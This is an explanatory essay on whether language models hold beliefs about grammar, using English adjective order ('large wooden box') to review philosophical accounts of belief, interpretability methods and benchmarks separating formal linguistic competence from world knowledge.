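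A better requirement is that a belief combine freely with other beliefs, but people's beliefs meet it only imperfectly. Someone may know that a shop closes on Mondays, know that it is Monday, and still walk there. Because mental states meet such requirements imperfectly, *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues for an account based on action instead. On such an account, always saying "large wooden box" might count for more than being unable to reason about the order. Waights Hickman argues instead that speakers have real knowledge of their language, which is implicit but still accessible to reason. This knowledge is about meaning, so it would extend to adjective order only if the order depends on meaning, as most of the theories claim.

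A standard for belief can also be too generous. Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that there is some reason to call even that stimulation a belief, because the perceiver uses it as a premise. Stich answers that inference can involve states other than beliefs. If it couldn't, we would need a new word for the states we now call beliefs. Every layer of a neural network uses the results of the layer before it, so by a standard like Harman's, the network might have beliefs at every layer. Saying that it has a belief about adjective order would then tell us little.

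### A belief has more than one use

Evans (1981), in *Reply*, gave a different reason for denying that grammar is belief, and Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains and develops it. A rat that has been sick after eating something may avoid that food. We might casually say that it believes the food is poisonous, but all it can do with this "belief" is stay away. A person who believes the same thing may avoid the food, keep it from their family, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want.

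On this view, a speaker's grasp of the rules of language is like the rat's state. Wright says that a speaker's supposed implicit knowledge of what each word contributes to a sentence's meaning serves only to form beliefs about what sentences mean. He cannot think of any desire that would lead the speaker to use it for something else. John Campbell objected that knowing the plot of *Bleak House* doesn't serve many purposes either. Wright replies that knowing the plot does serve many purposes in the relevant sense, because its effect on a person's behaviour varies with their other beliefs and desires.

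Sensitivity to adjective order may have more uses than the rat's aversion. A novelist can have a foreign character say "wooden large box", a teacher can correct a pupil, and a detective can infer from the odd order that a letter is a forgery. Evans could reply that these people first notice what sounds natural to them, form a belief about it, and then use that belief. Researchers could test this in a language model by weakening the internal direction that makes it put size before material, then checking whether it also gets worse at imitating the novelist's character and correcting the pupil. If these abilities declined together, one state would be serving several purposes.

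Evans preferred to describe what speakers have as dispositions with internal causes. He imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. A speaker might have 100 separate states, one for each sentence, or twenty states, one for each word. In the second case, two states would work together whenever the speaker understood a sentence. It would count in favour of the twenty states if people who learned some of the sentences could understand new ones made of the same words, or if people who lost the ability to understand one sentence tended to lose it for others that shared a word with it.

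Wright agrees that such evidence would matter but doubts that it would support a theory of what the words mean. One could list the meanings of the 100 sentences and add that a single state helps cause the speaker's response to every sentence containing a particular name. The same problem arises for interventions on language models. If changing one direction altered the order of hundreds of adjective pairs, this would reveal a common cause, but it wouldn't show that the cause represents English speakers as putting size first, or that it represents anything.

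### Does the state have to be true?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) identifies beliefs by their standard of correctness, which is truth. If you believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. There would be nothing wrong with only imagining it.

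Hofweber and colleagues argue that no state of a model that has only been pre-trained has this standard. Its internal states do their job if they help it predict text. A simple but false picture of the world might predict the text best, and a network with that picture would then be working as it should. They grant for the sake of argument that the network represents the world, so their objection applies even to a model with a detailed picture of the world.

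Further training can change the function of a model's states. If human raters reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers acquire the function of being truthful and can become beliefs. Adding a camera that lets the model respond to its surroundings might have the same effect. Pre-training on text that the developers chose because it is true might also work, but text that merely happens to be true is not enough. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they think is true, so the connection with truth may be weaker than it seems.

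Their argument is strongest for facts such as the location of Paris. A million web pages could repeat the same mistake about Paris, and a good predictor would repeat it too. Claims about usage are different, because the text is a sample of usage. If people write "large wooden" on a million pages, they can't be wrong about how they write, so a model that predicts their text well will usually be right about their adjective order.

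A good predictor of text has to give a common mistake, such as "the key to the cabinets are", a fairly high probability. That probability is right as an estimate of what people write but would be wrong as a judgement of grammar. This problem mostly doesn't arise with adjective order, because it is a soft constraint and the claim at issue is about what speakers usually say and find natural.

A model can also fit its training text but be wrong about English speakers if the text is unrepresentative. Suppose English speakers put "large" before "wooden" 95% of the time, but sellers listing keywords in catalogues do so only 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If catalogues supply a tenth of the examples in the training text, the overall share is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%, and a model that matches it will still prefer the usual order. If catalogues supply four fifths, the share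 falls to 43%. A model that fits this text perfectly will prefer "wooden large", at least when nothing shows what kind of text it is in, and will therefore be wrong about English speakers.

Apart from such cases, a model that fits the text is also right about usage. Hofweber and colleagues' discussion of text that happens to be true suggests that this isn't enough for belief, although applying it to grammar is an inference from their argument. They also mention animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow knows nothing about it.

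Training corrects a network, whereas nothing corrects a track in snow that the wind has blurred. If the network started to prefer "wooden large", its predictions would get worse and training would push it back. Its match with speakers' usage is therefore no accident. However, training corrects the network only when it fails to match the text. If the text included too many catalogues, training would push the network away from what speakers do. The text's agreement with speakers' usage is enough for the model to carry reliable information about English speakers, but it doesn't make being right about them the standard that the model's state has to meet.

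Post-training for truthfulness might supply that standard, but mainly for what the chatbot says about English. Raters can reward true answers about adjective order, but when they rate stories they reward prose they like. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning suggests that this doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to ordinary usage. Post-training could therefore turn the state that produces the answers into a belief while leaving the state that orders adjectives in stories largely unchanged.

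### Four criteria for something like a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask the more practical question of when it is useful to treat something inside a model as a belief. They look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text. The representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used by the model, though it can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

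These criteria fit a model's representation of the claim "English speakers put size adjectives before material adjectives" better than they fit the state that makes "wooden" more probable after "large". Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic representations in general, such as a representation of a noun as plural. Applying the criteria to both the representation of the claim and the state that changes the probability of "wooden" is still useful, because the two may be separate.

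Accuracy requires the model to mark claims correctly where the truth is settled and the model can be expected to know it. Claims about the order of "large" and "wooden" would qualify, but claims about the order of shape and colour adjectives would not, because speakers hardly care which comes first. The ordering state would do well, since the Pythia models usually prefer the order that writers use. For explicit claims, a probe has to find how the model marks them as true or false, and it can easily pick up something else. In an earlier study, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained to detect true sentences. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A test on adjective order would therefore need negated sentences such as "English speakers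 do not usually put material before size".

Coherence means that a model should judge a claim the same way however it is worded, and should judge related claims consistently. A model that accepts "'Large' comes before 'wooden'" should also accept "'Wooden' comes after 'large'" and reject "'Wooden' comes before 'large'". If it accepts that opinion comes before size and size before material, it should accept that opinion comes before material. The ordering state can be similarly coherent. A model that prefers "lovely large" and "large wooden" should also prefer "lovely wooden". But this is weaker evidence of belief, because any system that gives each adjective a number and sorts by those numbers will show the same pattern.

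Uniformity means that the same method of reading the mark should work across many subjects. Researchers could train a probe on true and false sentences about cities and numbers, then try it on sentences about adjective order. If it worked, the model would be marking claims about English in the same way as claims about cities and numbers. There is some evidence against such a general mark. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences can differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. The ordering state would almost certainly fail the uniformity test, because a method that reads a preference between two adjectives can't also read whether the model treats a claim about Paris as true.

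The last criterion, use, requires the mark to influence what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Herrmann and Levinstein think use is easier to test for grammar than for belief. For example, if researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are".

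The corresponding intervention for adjective order would shift the model's representation of the claim that size adjectives come before material adjectives towards "false". The model might then stop correcting a learner who writes "wooden large box", and it might also start writing that way itself. If it changed its corrections but kept writing "large wooden box", the model would have something like a belief about adjective order, but that belief would not determine how it orders adjectives in its own writing.

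On these criteria, the explicit claim is a better candidate for belief than the ordering state. The ordering state is accurate and in use, but that is not enough to make it a belief, since the same is true of a good spelling checker.

### Predicting many answers from one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether assuming that a model has beliefs helps to predict what it does, leaving its internal states aside. They draw on interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if they predict its actions well enough, assuming that it is rational. Specifically, they ask whether one hidden number can predict a model's answers to many differently worded prompts about the same case.

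The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. The models had to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case. In three, it had to say how likely something was, in different formats, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with a stated probability threshold, penalties for the two kinds of error, or the terms of a bet. If a bet wins four points or loses one, for example, a model should accept it when the chance of winning is above 20%.

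Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a single degree of belief z between 0 and 1 for each case, and that each yes-or-no decision depends on it in this way:

log odds of "yes" = α + β · log odds of z

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if α = 0, β = 2 and z = 0.8, the odds for z are 4 to 1 and the odds of "yes" are 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

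Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For example, they used the three probability judgements to predict all 13 decisions. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. Predictions for the best models remained accurate on a kind of decision or an area that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

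The weaker models' decisions also depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to an equivalent decision with a stated threshold. The strongest models hardly did this. For the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together.

This supports the idea that one can measure a capable model's degree of belief with a simple question. Hofweber and colleagues propose doing so with the probabilities of its replies to "Is it the case that p?":

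credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

Here assent is the total probability of replies such as "yes" and "sure", and dissent is the total probability of replies such as "no". Suppose we ask a model whether English puts size before material, and it assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.15 and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence in the rule is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15), or 0.8. This credence is different from how strongly the model prefers "large wooden box" to "wooden large box" in its own text. A model could be only fairly confident in the rule and still prefer the first order by 100 to 1.

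Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Sixteen displays connected to one thermometer would also be predictable from a single number. But the displays only repeat the reading, whereas the better models turned the same degree of belief into suitable decisions under different costs and payoffs. This is closer to what Evans asked for, which was one state that serves several purposes. But the prompts all asked openly about the same uncertain fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a belief would also affect how a model writes when nobody is asking about it.

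### A similar test for grammar

Ordinary English would suit this test poorly, because a good model will be nearly certain that "large" comes before "wooden", and a hidden number that is almost the same in every case can't predict much. Researchers would need cases where the evidence varies, such as several hundred invented dialects of English, each described in a short passage. In one passage, a speaker might say "a wooden large box" three times. Another might contain one example of each order, or a remark by a visitor who doesn't speak the dialect well.

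In some prompts, researchers would ask the model directly how likely it is that the dialect puts material adjectives first. In others, they would ask it to correct a learner, accept a bet or decide which of two letters a native speaker wrote. The test should also include prompts without a question. In these, the model would continue a story with dialogue in the dialect, and researchers would compare the probabilities of the two orders. If a single probability inferred from the model's answers also predicted the order in the dialogue, the belief would extend to how the model writes.

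A clear description of a dialect allows a stricter test. Suppose the model reads that people in a certain valley speak ordinary English except that they put material before size. If it believes this, it should have a villager say "a plastic huge bucket", even though it has not read that phrase, and restore the usual order when it translates the villager into standard English. A visitor from London in the same story should still say "a huge plastic bucket". The villagers' subject–verb agreement should not change, and neither should their order of opinion and size, as in "lovely large".

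Copying could produce some of this, so the test needs controls. One version of the text should quote "wooden large box" as a mistake the villagers never make. A model that merely repeats recent phrases would still become more likely to write it. In another version, the person who described the dialect should later admit making it up. A belief ought to weaken when its source proves unreliable, whereas the effect of having just read a phrase should remain.

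Passing would also be some evidence about what the model's beliefs are about. The valley doesn't exist, so the training text contains nothing from it, and a belief about how its people speak could not be a belief about the training text. Passing would show that the model can represent speakers' habits and use them in writing, though it wouldn't prove that the model's ordinary preference for "large wooden" is also about speakers.

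A belief about the valley would last only as long as the conversation, while the usual preference is in the model's weights. Smolin and Wilder found a similar difference between a model and its individual conversations. They had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. For a typical case, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. It may therefore be more accurate to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation than to the model as a whole.

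A model might answer every question about the valley correctly but still have the villagers slip back into saying "large wooden box". People trying to speak an unfamiliar dialect probably make the same mistake, because habit is stronger than something they have just read. Without results from people on the same task, such slips wouldn't show that the model lacks the belief.

### Objections to speaking of belief at all

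Some sceptics would reject even a model that passed every version of this test. In 2022 Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model could similarly track the truth because doing so helps with prediction. This reply answers Shanahan's argument as they present it, but it doesn't answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a model may track the truth and ask whether its states are defective when they don't track it.

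Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's answers don't mean anything. When somebody says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend this point to all language, since any string of letters could mean countless things and only its users' attitudes connect it to one set of conventions. In their view, a language model has no suitable attitudes. Its answer that size adjectives come before material adjectives would then be neither a statement about English nor an expression of belief.

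They don't require speakers to be aware of these attitudes. They define an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary with their properties. This definition allows ordinary speakers to have implicit beliefs about their language, so it is more generous than Stich's or Evans's view. For a language model, the question is whether its internal units correspond to anything in the language.

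One of their reasons for saying no is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning it has, but that is true only when the token enters the network, before later layers mix in the context. They also say that a transformer has no way of knowing whether its numbers stand for language, a protein or the brain activity of a fish. But nerve signals aren't labelled as coming from the eye or the ear either, and people still have beliefs about what they see. What a signal represents presumably depends on where it comes from and what the rest of the system does with it.

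Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger point is that a model trained only on text has had no contact with boxes or wood. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answer that words can refer because of how a community has used them. Someone who has read nothing about the mathematician Peano except one false sentence can still talk about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, citing Saul Kripke, that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model can't have such an intention, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument either way.

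This problem is less serious for beliefs about adjective order than for beliefs about boxes, because a model does have contact with words and their order. It doesn't disappear, because the belief that size adjectives come before material adjectives is also about size and material, whereas the belief that "large" usually comes before "wooden" is only about words.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a distinct concept of knowledge for language models. With this concept, we could say that a model has learned something real about English adjective order without settling whether it has beliefs in the human sense. We would still need to decide what counts as this kind of knowledge, including whether a model has it if it always writes "large wooden box" but cannot adjust when it reads about the valley.

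## Where knowledge of language stops short of knowledge of the world

A model that knows English adjective order can tell that "a tall wooden tower" sounds right and "an iron tall tower" sounds odd without knowing what the Eiffel Tower is made of. Yet the first phrase is false of the tower, which is iron, and the second is true. Researchers could test for both kinds of knowledge by comparing all four combinations of order and material. The table gives invented log probabilities for each phrase after "The Eiffel Tower is".

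| Order | Iron (true) | Wooden (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Size first | a tall iron tower: −9.0 | a tall wooden tower: −12.5 |
| Material first | an iron tall tower: −14.0 | a wooden tall tower: −17.0 |

The difference within each column is the order preference, 5.0 for iron and 4.5 for wood. The difference within each row is how much higher the model scores the true material, 3.5 in the usual order and 3.0 in the other. A model trained on no text about the tower might have the same order preferences but give iron and wood equal probability. Comparing only "an iron tall tower" with "a tall wooden tower" would mix up the two effects. The false phrase, the wooden one, scores 1.5 higher because order makes more difference than material.

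The row differences also need a control, because either "iron" or "wooden" may be more common before "tower". Researchers can keep the phrase the same and change the subject. "A tall iron tower" should be more probable after "The Eiffel Tower is" than after "The lookout tower that the scouts built from logs is", and the opposite should be true of "a tall wooden tower".

Kevin Meng edited GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, which shows that an edit can change a fact in a model and leave the model's language intact.

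### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, which words fit where in a sentence, and how words combine. Adjective order is part of this knowledge. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, including logic and mathematics, knowledge of facts such as what the Eiffel Tower is made of, keeping track of a situation as a text describes it, and working out what other people think.

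They warn against inferring from a model's fluency that it must also reason well, and against inferring from its bad arithmetic or false statements that it hasn't learned the language.

Their main evidence for the distinction comes from studies of the human brain. Certain regions respond when people read or hear sentences but not when they do sums, listen to music or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. People with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange.

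Mahowald and colleagues argued that models had come close to human-level formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was still uneven. For example, models could recognise the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they often failed to conclude that the semantics was too. Most of the evidence of failure comes from GPT-4 and older models, so it doesn't show what models can do now. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that post-training has since made models much better at reasoning. The distinction could still be useful if models became excellent at both.

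The two kinds of competence also appear at different times in training. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 passed 80% on the BLiMP minimal pairs within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on false-belief tests. In one such test, for example, someone moves letters to another box while their owner is out, and the model has to predict where the owner will look. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that a model began to write well-formed text between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in its results on mathematics, science questions or common sense. Pythia's preference for the usual adjective order formed within about 4 billion tokens, so it seems to belong with the early skills.

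A model can learn much of a language's grammar long before it can reason about what people believe. But this doesn't prove that the two abilities are different in kind, since false-belief tests may just be harder. To pass one, a model has to follow a whole story, while on a BLiMP item it only has to give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one.

### Objections to the distinction

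Hanna and colleagues mention critics of the evidence from the brain. Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough think it relies too heavily on one type of brain scan, and Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated. Even if the evidence is sound, language models need not be organised like brains. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without separate parts could, in principle, behave like one that has them. *Large Language Models* (2023) defends the distinction between formal and functional language use as useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain.

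Hanna and colleagues looked for such a separation inside models by comparing circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can still perform a task when researchers disrupt everything outside it. The team found circuits for five formal and five functional tasks in five models. If a model had one region for grammar, the circuits for formal tasks should share many components. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other.

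A second measure gave more support to the distinction. Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another, and found that circuits did better on tasks of the same kind, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other kind. So different parts of a network may do similar work. This is compatible with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that different types of agreement share some units, although no unit is involved in every rule of grammar.

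Another objection comes from construction grammar, which treats a language as a large set of learned pairings of form and meaning. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) accepts that some skills don't depend on a particular language, since bilingual people use the same ones in both languages. It argues that a model can learn functional competence where text reflects it, but has trouble with what people gain from a lifetime of using language with a body and among other people. On this view, what a model can learn depends less on whether something counts as grammar than on whether people's writing gives enough evidence of it.

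### Can models tell what is plausible?

One test of a model's knowledge of the world is whether it can tell plausible events from implausible ones. In 2023 Carina Kauf and colleagues used pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences are grammatical, so a preference for the first can't come from a rule of grammar alone. Kauf's team found that the probability a model gave a sentence was also affected by superficial features such as word frequency, which made it an unreliable guide to plausibility.

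A model may also have read about teachers buying laptops and never about laptops buying teachers. To make such associations less useful, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, wrote sentences that are plausible in one context and implausible in another. One context is "The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left." In the other, Ali turns right. The model then has to judge "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". It gets the item fully right if

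P(T1 | C1) > P(T1 | C2) and P(T2 | C2) > P(T2 | C1)

C1 and C2 are the two contexts, and T1 and T2 are the sentences that fit them. Each comparison keeps the sentence the same and changes only the context, so it doesn't matter whether "right" is more common than "left". A model scores half a point if it gets only one comparison right, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The test has 4,374 items in 11 areas, according to the abstract (4,400 in the main text). Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. The best, a 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon, scored 0.80 overall, while people scored 0.95. The table shows six of the areas.

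| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Material dynamics (what one can do with a material) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Physical dynamics (how things move) | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Material properties | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Physical relations | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Spatial relations | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Every model did worse than people overall, and the models were weakest on physical and spatial relations. But the small model phi-1.5 did better than people on physical dynamics. People also made mistakes. If a bakery is north of Chao and Chao turns around, the bakery is still north, but many participants accepted the claim that it was now south.

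People rated how much sense each combination made on a scale from 1 to 5, while the main model scores come from string probabilities. Most models did worse when asked for ratings, and some gave every item the same rating.

The models also seem to have relied partly on word associations. They tended to be more accurate on items where a simple measure of how closely the words are related did better, even though that measure scored only 0.39 overall. People's accuracy didn't follow this pattern. Changing the names and objects in the items shouldn't affect the answers, but it moved some models' scores by about 7 percentage points.

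These models date from 2019 to 2024, so current models may score higher. A limited search found no published EWoK results for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether spatial relations are still hard for them.

### Separating the unlikely from the impossible

A model might represent plausibility internally even when string probability is a poor measure of it. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025; ICLR 2026), Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for such a representation using four categories of event. Chilling a drink with ice is commonplace, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical.

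For each pair of categories, they collected matching sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer and one about baking it inside a sigh. They recorded the model's activations at the final full stop, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two matching sentences, and v is a direction in the model's activations. To classify a new pair, the researchers checked which sentence's activations extended farther along v. They found the directions using one set of sentences and tested them on three other sets, which included different kinds of impossible event, such as someone being born with two wings.

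In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or outperformed string probability for every pair of categories. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports that they distinguished even improbable events from impossible ones with roughly 85% accuracy. The smaller models gave mixed results. The study covered 11 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026.

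The directions were especially useful where word associations are misleading. A traveller could fund scientific research, though it would be unusual, but a microscope could not. Because "microscope" is closely associated with "scientific research", string probability tended to favour the impossible event, while the directions usually identified the possible one.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. They give examples for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

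| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

They chose these examples themselves, but the directions also gave better predictions across the full sets of sentences. This is good evidence that the models distinguish kinds of event in a way that partly matches people's judgments.

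The evidence that language models use the distinction between impossible events and other events is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues added a direction for impossible events to a small Gemma model, its suggestions for measuring furniture changed from a tape measure or ruler to things like a telescope. But it also suggested a camera and a laser, which are possible ways to measure it. They call this evidence preliminary.

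The directions don't completely separate plausibility from grammar either. The direction for improbable and impossible events also correlated with people's ratings of how grammatical a sentence was. Wang and colleagues' probe for grammaticality was more selective, since it did worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

More importantly, a model can judge plausibility well and still get facts wrong. Someone could build a tall wooden tower, so a model could sort all four kinds of event perfectly and still describe the Eiffel Tower as wooden. Researchers have to test factual knowledge separately.

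*Beyond Questions* (2026) asks models from 2025 and 2026 to state what they know about people, places and other entities, including 100 that don't exist. GPT-5.4 made up 213 facts about 22 of the non-existent entities, DeepSeek V3.2 made up 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made up 617 about 91. So all three sometimes described things that don't exist, though GPT-5.4, the best of them, made up nothing about most of the 100.

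How readily a model answers also affects its results. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30.6% of the expected facts instead of 17.2%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. At low effort it often left out facts that it could state at high effort, so an omission didn't always mean that it lacked the knowledge.

### Answering by sentence pattern

Knowledge of language can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue that models associate certain syntactic templates, or sequences of word classes, with certain subjects. In their example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with a similar sequence of word classes.

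A similar test could compare "What is the Eiffel Tower made of?" with "What is the Eiffel Tower accused of?" A model that answered "iron" to both would be following the sentence pattern and the name while ignoring the changed verb.

Shaib and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions by training three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. They tested the models on the original wording, on versions with words replaced by synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and on paraphrases with a different pattern. They also put facts of one type into the pattern for another. The table gives the share of responses with the answer that was correct for the original wording.

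| Parameters | Original wording | Antonyms | Random words | Pattern for another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 24% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 22% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 13% | 40% |

The models' error rate was 6% to 8% with the original wording and 49% to 60% with a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. When antonyms changed the meaning, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. Random words usually stopped them from giving it, so "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" isn't typical of this experiment.

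The experiment's design explains some of these errors. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote vague sentences, such as one saying that a subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. Paris is associated with France, but also with fashion and the Eiffel Tower, so the sentence pattern was one of the few clues to which type of fact the researchers wanted. It made sense for the models to rely on it. The experiment shows that models can learn to rely on a pattern when it predicts the answer, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training teaches them to do this.

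They also tested existing models on whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the question, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was 85% accurate on familiar patterns and 48% on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with the original wording, and unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonym too, so some drop was likely whatever the cause.

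Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on the relevant data. They didn't test models that reason before answering, which might detect that a question makes no sense.

### Why there is no sharp border

Adjective order depends on meaning. To put "large" before "wooden" in a new phrase, a speaker needs to know something about the properties these words describe, such as that one is a size and the other a material, or that people disagree more about what is large than about what is wooden.

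Mahowald and colleagues count knowledge of what words mean and how they combine as formal competence, and general knowledge of concepts as functional competence. Knowing that "wooden" means "made of wood" would be formal, and knowing that wooden boxes burn would be functional. The rule for adjective order also seems to require knowing that wood is a material, and it is less clear which kind of competence that belongs to.

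Some exceptions to the usual order require knowledge of the world as well as of the language. To see why "a Chinese brown bear" is fine, a speaker has to know that brown bears are a kind of bear. A model could get this phrase right by learning that "brown bear" is a common pair of words, but the pair is common partly because the animal exists.

The order also carries information back to the reader. Suppose somebody reads "a large vost box" without knowing what "vost" means, and thinks it equally likely to describe a material or an opinion, like "lovely". Suppose also that material adjectives come after "large" 95% of the time and opinion adjectives 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that "vost" describes a material is now

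0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

The order has told the reader what sort of property the word probably describes. It hasn't said whether the Eiffel Tower is vost.

The association between adjectives and nouns also carries information about the world. If "wooden" occurs more often with "box" than with "cloud", that is partly because there are wooden boxes and no wooden clouds. But people tend not to write down what everyone already knows, which distorts this information. Ivanova and colleagues mention that text often leaves out visually obvious facts, such as that bananas are usually yellow. A model that used the frequency of "yellow banana" to estimate how many bananas are yellow would get the wrong number.

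Some test items meant to measure knowledge of the world also measure knowledge of language. EWoK includes items on whether a thing that occupies more space than another is bigger, and whether B is to the right of A if A is to the left of B. Ivanova and colleagues classify these as knowledge of the world, but anyone who knows what "bigger", "left" and "right" mean can answer them. The low scores on physical and spatial relations may therefore partly reflect a weak grasp of word meanings, knowledge that Mahowald and colleagues would count as formal competence. If so, the older models had mastered less of the language than their grammar results suggested.

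### Do a model's words refer to anything?

"The Eiffel Tower is a tall wooden tower" is false only if "the Eiffel Tower" refers to the tower in Paris. If a model's words refer to nothing, the sentence isn't false as a statement by the model, though a reader may still take it as a statement about the tower.

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which connects language to things outside it. They could accept that a model learns adjective order perfectly, since text shows the order directly. But text can only describe the Eiffel Tower, and a model trained only on text has had no sensory contact with the tower or with iron.

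Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the history of the text may be enough to connect a model's use of a tower's name to the tower, since the text goes back to people who saw the tower and named it.

Their argument draws on externalism, which Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s. On this view, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies externalism to AI systems and argues that we can't learn what "Paris" refers to in "John is in Paris" by examining only the speaker. If this is right, even a complete map of a model's circuits would not show whether "Eiffel Tower" refers to the tower.

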